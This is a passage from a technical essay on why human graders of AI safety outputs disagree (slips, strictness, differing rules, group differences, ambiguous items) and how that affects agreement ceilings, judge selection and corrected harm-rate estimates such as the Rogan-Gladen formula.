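
Graders also disagree about severity when they choose between named categories. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) gives the dataset's original alpha as 0.46. Agreement was similar in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), where three annotators labelled tweets as hate, offensive or neutral and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50.

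In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at the 950 posts in HateXplain's test set on which the crowdworkers disagreed. On 405 of them (42.6%), the crowdworkers were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". They disagreed on 68% of the posts that most of them labelled offensive, compared with 51% for hateful and 36% for normal. But "offensive" is the middle category, so small errors in either direction would also produce more disagreement there.

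The crowdworkers had highlighted the words that justified their labels, which allowed a check for careless reading. In the 405 disputed posts, the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped by 0.59 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people read the same content and applied different thresholds.

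This is decent evidence against misreading, but weaker evidence for stable thresholds. If a short post contains one slur, almost everyone will highlight it, even if they then pick a label hastily. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post can't separate thresholds from noise. A better test would follow individual annotators across posts, because those with a low threshold should keep choosing "hateful" where others choose "offensive". This looks feasible, since 106 annotators each labelled at least 50 of the training posts.

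### Differences in rules

Graders differ in their rules when they consistently apply different definitions of harm. Suppose a user with a cold asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the model gives the dose printed on the packet. One grader flags any medical advice that doesn't refer the user to a doctor. Another accepts accurate advice on any topic but flags swearing, which the first grader doesn't mind. Each flags responses that the other passes, so neither is simply stricter. In the test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a rule like the first grader's, marking most advice in regulated fields unsafe.

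Such disagreements concentrate in certain topics, so it helps to tabulate the labels separately for each topic. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 responses in the running table give medical advice. If the 80 responses that only A flags were spread evenly across topics, about 8 of them would give medical advice. If 60 of them did, A would probably have a rule about medical advice. However, graders who differ only in strictness also disagree more on topics with many borderline responses. Reading the graders' reasons can help to show which explanation is right.

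In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer graders' rules from their labels alone. They had five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the responses. BeaverTails has no detailed guidelines on what counts as unsafe, which leaves graders room to apply their own rules.

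The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in the dataset that bear on safety, and the researchers condense the list into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each response, about ten on average, without judging whether they are harmful there.
3. For each grader, a simple statistical model learns to predict the labels from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and another learns rules of the form "unsafe if these concepts appear together". Both treat a response as safe unless some concept counts against it.
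4. The researchers compare two graders by listing the concepts or rules that only one grader's model uses.

As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. The method is less reliable for subtle differences. On new BeaverTails responses, the simple models predicted the five graders' labels incorrectly 17% to 29% of the time, while the graders disagreed with one another on only 10% to 20% of responses. A small difference between two inferred policies could therefore easily be an error of the method.

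Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to people, using DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. They compared each rater's inferred rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels, and found three common departures:

- Some raters flagged conversations in which only the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response.
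- Some flagged responses that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some flagged follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

The raters who judged the user had misunderstood the task, while the others had taken a position on questions that the instructions left open. A retest would not distinguish the two groups, because raters who misunderstand a task can still apply the wrong rule consistently.

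### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Experts can follow different rules even after training together. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session practising on examples, the psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score responses from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the criterion.

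Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the model's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 3.8. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high ratings only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

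The interviews suggest that A and C apply different rules, though from the ratings alone C would look like a stricter version of A. A response that fully meets A's standard can fail C's because it lacks one sentence. People don't always explain their own judgments accurately, but C's explanation fits the ratings well.

Alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist rated a response high, the others systematically rated it low. A constant gap between raters alone can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither ranked any response above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests a constant gap rather than opposite rankings.

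The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for each, and least about responses concerning ADHD, with an average of 0.46. Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians tolerate different levels of risk and differ on how directive a model should be. It's unclear whether C also saw more harm in the responses than A did, because the paper describes a high harm score as good in one place and as bad in another.

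### Spread or opposite camps

When several people rate each response, the pattern of their ratings offers another clue. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an index that is high when raters split into opposite camps and low when they cluster in the middle:

**opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)**

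One of Zhang and Çöltekin's examples is a comment that criticises men for calling their girlfriends insulting names. Three of five annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. If one had chosen "no", three "maybe" and one "yes", it would have been 2 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.16. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators react to the quoted insults and others to the comment's purpose, which would mean they apply different rules. The index describes one item at a time, so the evaluator still has to check whether the same annotators agree with each other across items.

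### Differences between groups of people

When two groups of graders differ in how often they flag an output, graders agree less between groups than within them. Suppose a model jokes that grandparents can't work a phone, and 70% of older graders would flag the joke but only 20% of younger ones would. Two older graders would then agree 58% of the time and two younger graders 68% of the time, while an older and a younger grader would agree only 38% of the time.

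Any split of a small panel into groups will produce some gap between them by chance. To allow for this, an evaluator can reassign the graders to groups at random many times and see how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

Research on such differences predates the current work on chatbots. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged online comments more toxic than a control group did. DICES includes raters' demographics so that researchers can study these differences for chatbots. Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors predicted disagreement in that dataset.

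Later work on DICES gives examples of what the groups disagree about. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues report that Millennial raters judged this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this suggestion unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

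These examples are plausible, but with 350 conversations and several ways to divide the raters, a few similar differences would appear even between random groups of raters. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the patterns to predict what any individual will think and don't claim that demographics cause the differences.

Ford and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of age or gender on harm ratings, but they had only 29 annotators. Compared with the youngest group, annotators aged 35 to 44 had between 0.36 and 1.08 times the odds of rating a response harmful, a range that includes both a large difference and no difference.

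### Noise or information?

Taking a majority vote assumes that there is one right answer and that disagreement is noise. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) objects that several labels can be right at once. It uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", which implies that the different views can't all be right.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement among graders is noise depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. To identify sexist language, graders have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so differences between them are worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll add that inattention and unclear guidelines create noise in subjective tasks too, so an evaluator can't keep every disagreement.

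In one study, annotators sorted their own disagreements by cause. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators described what toxic Reddit comments imply. They later went back over 47 English comments with one another's answers in view, corrected their errors and classified what remained. The results for two of the questions were:

| | Is the implication positive, neutral or negative? | Is it about a situation, a quality or behaviour? |
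|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed from the start | 55% | 38% |
| Disagreed because of an error | 21% | 11% |
| Gave different answers that were both correct | 2% | 23% |
| Interpreted the comment differently | 6% | 15% |
| None of these | 15% | 13% |

(Where several causes applied, the table counts the lowest one.)

Errors explain nearly half of the disagreements on the first question but fewer than a fifth on the second. So the share of disagreement that is noise rather than information can vary between questions, even with the same annotators and comments. The study may understate error, since people who can see a colleague's answer may be reluctant to call it wrong. It also covers only comments that all three had agreed were toxic, so it can't show why people disagree about whether something is toxic.

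Treating disagreement as noise is most justified when graders slip. Repeated runs of model judges show that slips can be frequent, and taking a majority removes some of them. The psychiatrists provide the strongest reason to treat disagreement as information, because C's ratings match a rule that C could state and defend. HateXplain also supports treating disagreement as information, but its evidence is weaker because it lacks repeat labels.

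Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions rather than from differences in people's values. When annotators labelled 400 tweets for *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), they agreed only moderately without explicit criteria, but some pairs agreed nearly perfectly with them. A developer who wants graders to apply a written policy can use such disagreements to find gaps in it, like the one the DICES raters found when they flagged follow-up questions. The developer can then decide what the policy should require and have the graders relabel those responses.

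Tighter instructions can also lead graders to agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers defined television violence so precisely that their labellers agreed well. But the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

An evaluator who wants to know what users themselves find harmful needs to see where graders disagree, and a majority vote hides this. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe. Averaging also hides disagreement. When psychiatrist A gives a response a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

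## What rescaling does to each kind of disagreement

A ceiling based on human agreement depends only on how often graders agree, not on why they disagree. In the three invented examples below, the reasons for disagreement differ, but graders A and B always give the same label to 80 of 100 responses, so the ceiling is 80%. The floor is 50%, the agreement expected from a coin toss.

- Slips: 50 of the responses are harmful. A and B have the same standard, but each of them mislabels 11.3% of the responses at random. Both are right on 78.7% and both are wrong on 1.3%, which adds up to 80%.
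- Strictness: A and B rank the responses in the same order of severity. A flags the worst 60 and B flags the worst 40.
- Rules: both flag the same 40 responses. A also flags 10 that give medical advice without sending the user to a doctor, and B also flags 10 that contain swearing.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slips | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |
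| Strictness | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.62 |
| Rules | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |

Slips and rules give the same table, so any coefficient computed from it is the same for both. (Like kappa, S, pi, AC1 and phi are all 0.60 here.) The table for the strictness example differs, because B never flags a response that A passes, but kappa barely changes.

### Asking graders to label again

Having graders label some responses a second time shows whether they disagree because of slips or because they follow different rules. A gives the same label again 80% of the time in the slips example, which is also how often A agrees with B, and 100% of the time in the rules example. Relabeling 20 randomly chosen responses is nearly enough to tell the two apart, because a grader who slips this often would repeat all 20 labels only about 1% of the time.

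Relabelling only the disputed responses is even more efficient. In the slips example, one of the two graders must have slipped on each of these, and either is equally likely to have done so, so A would change about half of the labels. If both graders relabel the disputed responses, they will disagree on only 20% of them in the slips example, but on all of them in the other two.

Real graders can be stable and still disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. When the raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. This suggests that each rater applied their own standard consistently. But one-point changes can lower alpha quite a bit on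 a five-point scale, so slips may still explain some of the disagreement.

A changed label isn't always a slip, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently. Each reading went through much the same sequence of labels but started it one step earlier or later. This is a single reader on an unusual task, but a grader of harmful content could drift similarly, perhaps becoming stricter about financial advice after reading about a fraud. The grader's self-agreement would then fall even though they had labelled every response carefully.

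Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used a second round of grading to estimate several sources of disagreement together. In their data, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether one followed from the other, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators assessed everyone's labels and explanations in a blinded review. The paper's statistical models give a typical label about an 18% chance of departing from the consensus, but only about a 7% chance that its own author would later reject it. Annotators seem to have stood by many of the labels that a majority vote would count as errors. However, the 7% is imprecise (95% interval 2% to 21%), and it's easier to accept an old label as reasonable than to choose it again unprompted.

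Chew and colleagues also propose looking at who accepts whose labels. If annotators disagree mainly because some items are confusing, all annotators should have trouble with the same items. If some pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, they probably share an interpretation.

### What more graders add

In the slips example, adding graders brings the majority grade closer to the truth. A majority of three is right on 96.5% of responses, and a majority of five on 98.8%. Loukina and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged the scores of up to 50 simulated graders with random errors. The measured performance of an automated scoring system approached its true performance, even when the individual graders were poor.

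In the rules example, adding graders reveals only what share of the pool follows each set of rules. Suppose 70% of the available graders share A's rules and 30% share B's. The majority of a large panel will flag the medical advice and pass the swearing. A panel drawn from a pool with the opposite proportions would do the reverse. Both panels would report 50 harmful responses out of 100, but they would disagree about 20 of them, and neither result would help a developer who hasn't decided whether medical advice is allowed.

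Differences in strictness are similar, except that the mix of graders in the pool also changes the total number of responses labeled harmful. A large panel labels 60 responses harmful if most of its graders use A's threshold, and 40 if most use B's.

### How judges score in each example

In the slips example, a perfect judge agrees with each grader on 88.7% of responses, so its rescaled score is (0.887 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50), or 1.29. A judge that somehow reproduced all of A's labels, slips included, would score higher, at 1.33, because it would agree with A on 100% of responses and with B on 80%, for an average of 90%.

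In the other two examples, very different judges get that same 1.33:

| What the judge flags | Harmful responses reported | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Rescaled score, from the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strictness: the worst 40 | 40 | 80% | 100% | 1.33 |
| Strictness: the worst 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 1.33 |
| Strictness: the worst 60 | 60 | 100% | 80% | 1.33 |
| Rules: neither disputed topic | 40 | 90% | 90% | 1.33 |
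| Rules: swearing only | 50 | 80% | 100% | 1.33 |
| Rules: both disputed topics | 60 | 90% | 90% | 1.33 |

Any judge matches exactly one of the two graders on each disputed response, so the 20 disputed responses always add 10 percentage points to its average agreement. The judge could still score 1.33 even if it flagged the mildest of them and passed the most severe.

So the score depends only on the 80 responses that A and B agree about, and the low ceiling inflates the score even on those. Suppose a judge misses 10 of the 40 responses that both graders flag and makes no other mistakes on the undisputed ones. Its average agreement is 80% and its rescaled score is 1.00, which an evaluator would normally read as "as good as a human", even though the judge missed a quarter of the undisputed harm. If A and B had first resolved their disagreements, and the judge had matched their decisions on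 the disputed responses, the ceiling would be 100% and the same 10 misses would lower its score to 0.80.

These 20 responses don't affect Human-Ceiling Agreement, the score that He and colleagues built, because with two graders and two labels every disputed response gets a weight of 0. In these examples the score equals 1 minus twice the judge's error rate on the undisputed responses, measured against the graders' shared label. A perfect judge gets 0.97 in the slips example, because A and B both slipped on 1.3 of the 80 undisputed responses. In the strictness and rules examples, every judge in the table gets exactly 1.0.

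A bigger panel hardly changes this. If a large panel split 70 to 30 on the medical advice and 30 to 70 on the swearing, each of those responses would count about one thirty-ninth as much as a unanimous one. That difference is serious if the disputed responses are the ones a developer is worried about, and He and colleagues themselves advise reporting contested items separately and keeping them for human review.

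Annotators can disagree about a large share of responses. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, two annotators disagreed about whether 143 of 525 responses were harmful. Among the 382 on which they agreed, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the disputes by calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Counting all the disputed responses as safe would have given a rate of about 13%, and counting them all as harmful 40%. A judge could match the annotators on every response they agreed on and still report any rate in that range.

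### Patterned errors can flatter a judge

Random errors in human labels make a good judge look worse than it is, whereas patterned errors can make a judge look better. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data, for which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with one feature and five possible labels, then simulated a coder who either made mistakes at random or overused the least common label. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the coder's labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, against both the coder's labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of coder reliability and eight strengths of the relationship between the feature and the labels.

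When the coder's errors were random, the network was more accurate against the true labels than against the coder's. The errors had no pattern for it to learn, so it was often right where the coder was wrong. When the coder overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low values of kappa its accuracy was higher against the coder's labels than against the true ones.

The kappa at which the inflation began depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. If the feature predicted it very well, the inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55. For weaker relationships it began at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and for the weakest it could begin above 0.8, the usual threshold for reliable data. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single coefficient can establish that labels are good enough, because it doesn't show whether the disagreement is random.

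The same thing would happen to a judge trained on A's labels. In the slips example, it would learn the standard that A and B share, and could be right on every response while agreeing with A on only 88.7%. In the rules example, it would learn to flag medical advice and would agree with A on 100%. If the developer's policy allowed both medical advice and swearing, this judge would be wrong on 10% of responses, and testing it against A's labels would not reveal the errors. A language model judge that has never seen A's labels can have the same problem if it applies the same rule as A.

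To detect patterns, Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are associated on the items where they disagree. This doesn't work for binary labels such as harmful and harmless, because every disputed item has one of each and the association is perfect whatever the cause. Even with five labels, leaving out the items on which coders agree creates some association, which the test has to allow for. For binary labels, sorting the disputed items by topic works better. In the rules example, all 10 responses that only A flags give medical advice, and all 10 that only B flags contain swearing.

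### Responses with two defensible labels

So far each grader has had one label in mind for each response, even if they recorded a different one by mistake. But sometimes a grader thinks either label would be reasonable. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a song lyric that contains a slur, and the model translates it faithfully. A grader might call that harmful if the instructions cover any use of slurs and harmless if they cover only insults aimed at someone. If the instructions don't specify which, the grader has to pick.

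Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It can produce the same table as before. Say 30 of 100 responses are clearly harmful, 30 are clearly harmless and 40 could reasonably get either label. A and B agree on which responses belong in each group, but they each toss a coin to label each of the 40. On average, both flag the same 40 responses, each flags 10 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 40.

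Regrading can't tell this kind of disagreement apart from slips as easily as it can tell rules from slips, because self-agreement is 80% both here and in the slips example. The evaluator has to look at how the changed labels are spread across responses. Slips can fall on any response, while here 60 labels never change and the other 40 change half the time. If both graders relabel the disputed responses, they will still disagree on half of them, compared with a fifth in the slips example.

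A judge that labels the 60 clear responses correctly scores 1.00 on average, however it labels the other 40, so it could report either 30 or 70 harmful responses.

The more direct way to find such responses is to let graders select every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this a response set, as opposed to a forced choice of one label. A forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 40% of graders label a response harmful and 60% label it harmless when they have to choose. There are many possible explanations, including these two:

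| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Only "harmless" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Would accept "harmful" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone is sure | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Most could go either way | 10% | 30% | 60% | 70% |

In the second row, half of the undecided graders pick "harmful", so the forced-choice figure is 40%. A developer who wants to block anything that most people could reasonably call harmful should let the response through in the first situation and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can identify the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning the instructions cover what to do when several labels seem right. Adding a "maybe" option for such cases is one way to do this.

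The problem gets worse when judges and people resolve these cases differently. Two graders may accept the same labels for every response, but if one picks "harmful" when in doubt and the other picks "harmless", their forced choices will often conflict. When a model rated a summary negatively for fluency, the chance that it would also have accepted a positive rating ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

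Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen for their agreement with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge of toxic comments and Mistral Small the second worst when ranked by forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small was the best when ranked by response sets, and Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

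These figures depend on an assumption about which other labels the human graders would have accepted. Nobody knows this, because the graders had to choose a single label in all 11 tasks. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of possibilities based on how the models behaved, so the 31% is a plausible worst case rather than a typical loss. The size of the problem also varied between tasks, and on one of them, choosing by the usual kappa gave the right judge.

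The preferred score is the average squared difference between the share of human graders who would accept each label and the judge's probability of accepting it. Collecting response sets takes more work than collecting forced-choice labels, because graders have to consider every label and not just the first that seems right. But an evaluator who already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to start again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for a sample of 100 was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

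### Separate ceilings for graders, topics and groups

An evaluator who has only ordinary labels can still get more out of them by replacing the single ceiling with several.

The simplest step is to compare the judge with each grader separately. In the strictness example, a judge that agrees with A on 80% and with B on 100% has B's threshold, but the average of 90% doesn't show this. Separate comparisons don't always work. In the rules example, a judge that flags both disputed topics agrees with each grader on 90%, and so does a judge that flags neither.

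Using each grader's self-agreement also helps, because the judge then doesn't lose points for failing to predict slips. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how consistent each annotator is and compares a classifier's predictions with every annotator's stable opinion. With slips removed, a perfect judge in the slips example would reach 100%, while no judge in the strictness or rules examples could average more than 90%. On a test of toxic comments, the correction lowered a classifier's ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. (ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The evaluator needs enough labels from each person, and either repeat labels or a reliable way to estimate consistency without them.

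Setting a separate ceiling for each topic makes differences in rules easier to see. In the rules example, A and B agree on 0% of the medical advice, 0% of the swearing and 100% of everything else. On the two disputed topics, the "ceiling" is below the floor, so a rescaled score would be meaningless. But the evaluator can see exactly which two questions need an answer in the policy.

Agreement varies widely between topics. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports how often three annotators disagreed when labeling 392 conversations for each of three categories of harm. If there were two possible labels, each split vote contains one pair that agrees and two that don't, so the average agreement between two annotators can be calculated from the share of split votes. The last column shows the rescaled score of a judge that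 agreed with annotators on 90% of conversations in every category, with a coin toss as the floor.

| Category | Split votes per 1,000 conversations | Agreement between two annotators | Judge's rescaled score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 23 | 98.5% | 0.83 |
| Harassment | 43 | 97.1% | 0.85 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 79.9% | 1.34 |

The judge looks superhuman on non-violent crime only because the annotators agreed so little. The paper attributes some of their disagreement to a misunderstanding. They could assign a conversation to several categories but often chose just one, such as financial harm instead of non-violent crime. Better instructions could remove that kind of disagreement, so the 79.9% should not be treated as a limit on what a judge can achieve.

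The main drawback of separate ceilings is that each is estimated from a small sample. If an evaluator divides 1,000 responses evenly among 20 topics, each topic has 50. A ceiling of 80% then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is more than a third of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

Separate ceilings for groups of graders make sense when people agree more within groups than between them. The evaluator must still remove mistakes within each group without removing the group's views. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do this in *NUTMEG* with a statistical model that estimates each group's correct label for each item and how often each grader ignores that label. They tested it on 500 simulated items and 150 graders, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed about more items, majority votes and other standard ways of pooling labels became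 less accurate for the minority because they treated its views as errors. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because of a lack of data. With five labels per item and a fifth of graders in the minority, about a third of items would have no minority grader and another 41% would have only one, whose mistakes are hard to distinguish from the group's view. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little, so it could suggest a difference that doesn't exist. The method requires each grader's group membership, which means collecting personal information or inferring the groups from people's labels. It also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they were paying attention, which is true of almost no real demographic group.

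Even perfect group labels don't determine which group's view should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object that a majority vote settles this implicitly by overriding minorities. They propose that developers explicitly choose whose labels a classifier should follow, as if selecting a jury. A developer could do the same for a judge by choosing the panel's make-up before testing and reporting it with the score.

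### Scoring against the spread of labels

An evaluator can also drop the single pooled label and ask the judge to predict how graders will split. If half the graders would flag a response, the best prediction is 50%. In the rules example, a judge that predicted 50% for both the medical advice and the swearing would get full marks if the pool were evenly divided, without having to side with A or B.

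This is the wrong target when the disagreement comes from slips. In that example, 88.7% of a large panel would flag each harmful response and 11.3% would flag each harmless one. A perfect judge that gave 100% and 0% would be off by 11.3 percentage points on every response, and could improve its score only by predicting how often the graders slip. So the evaluator should measure the graders' self-agreement before choosing this method.

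Vague judges can also do well on disputed responses. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts about 0.5 for everything will be close to the vote on contested items, because those votes are also close to 0.5. The paper therefore adds two checks that a model always predicting 0.5 would fail. They test whether the model can rank contested items above those on which people agree, and whether its probabilities match the votes, so that items it gives 0.6 get about three votes out of five.

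When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which is large when the judge gives a low probability to a label that many people chose. In their experiments, this was usually the best forced-choice measure for selecting judges. The reverse divergence, from the judge's distribution to the human one, worked less well. For the fluency of summaries, using it led to selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude Sonnet 3.5, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

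Estimating the spread takes many labels per response. With ten graders, the standard error on an even split is 16 percentage points, so a vote of seven to three could easily come from a pool that is equally divided. Whether the extra labels are worth paying for depends on how much people disagree. *STABLEVAL* (2026) tested a method of ranking AI systems that accounts for disagreement. On MT-Bench, where annotators were rarely unanimous, its rankings changed much less than those from majority votes when the subset of annotators changed. On ConvAbuse, where annotators mostly agreed, all the methods produced similar rankings.

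## From judge labels to a rate of harmful outputs

Safety reports usually give the rate at which a model produces harmful output. A judge can agree well with people and still get that rate wrong, as the judge in the study of agents with memory did.

The share of responses that a judge flags as harmful has a floor and a ceiling. If no response were harmful, the judge would still flag some, at its false-positive rate. As the prevalence of harmful responses rises to 100%, the flag rate moves to the judge's true-positive rate, which is below 100% because the judge misses some harmful responses.

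### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge's flags are the harmful responses it catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

**flag rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)**

This is the general rescaling formula, with its floor and ceiling set by the judge's two error rates. The denominator is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges and estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge.

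If a judge with a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 25% of responses, the corrected rate of harmful outputs is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 20%. In a set of 1,000 responses with 200 harmful ones, this judge would correctly flag 170 and wrongly flag 80, for a total of 250.

| True rate | Judge's flag rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10.75% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |

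The flag rate matches the true rate of harmful outputs only when the true rate is 40%, because false alarms and misses then cancel out. The flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 40% and too low when it is above. It also understates differences between models, because each percentage point of real difference changes the flag rate by only 0.75 points.

If the same judge flags 8% of responses, the corrected rate is −2.7%, which is impossible. On 100 responses this could easily be chance, since a judge that flags 10% of harmless responses will flag eight or fewer out of 100 about a third of the time. On 1,000 responses, such a judge would flag 80 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the real false-positive rate on these responses is probably below 10%.

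*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to detect similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative corrected rates to zero. This is reasonable for a single published rate, but an evaluator who averages corrected rates over many topics should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero biases the average upward, as it did on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

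The correction can't help if the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on a food-ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives a rate of zero or less. The underlying judge had often described such problems in its notes, but the check failed a conversation only for crashes or under a few fixed rules.

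Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the rate of harmful outputs is below a limit. If the limit is 5%, the example judge would flag 13.75% of responses from a model exactly at the limit, so the evaluator can test whether the flag rate is convincingly below 13.75%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) develop a test of this kind that also allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

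### The correction follows the reference grader

"True" here means "according to whoever labelled the calibration set". Suppose a strict person, a lenient person and the judge all rank responses in the same order of severity. The strict person flags the worst 60%, the lenient person the worst 40% and the judge the worst 50%.

| Reference | Judge's true-positive rate | Judge's false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
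|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict person | 50/60 = 83.3% | 0/40 = 0% | 60% |
| Lenient person | 40/40 = 100% | 10/60 = 16.7% | 40% |

In both cases, the correction returns exactly the rate the reference person would have reported. It removes the judge's error relative to that person but not the disagreement between the two people. The uncorrected 50% is no more neutral, since it comes from the judge's own threshold. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that evaluators have already settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

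The correction also reproduces the reference person's errors. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and the judge is perfect, but the person mislabels a random tenth of the calibration set. That person flags 18% of responses, half of them harmless. The judge flags only the harmful half of these, so its true-positive rate appears to be 50%, and its false-positive rate appears to be 1.2%. The correction then changes the judge's accurate estimate of 10% to 18%. Using the majority label of three such people would reduce the corrected rate to 12.2%.

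### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The calibration set is usually small, and errors in the estimated floor and ceiling carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

**variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²**

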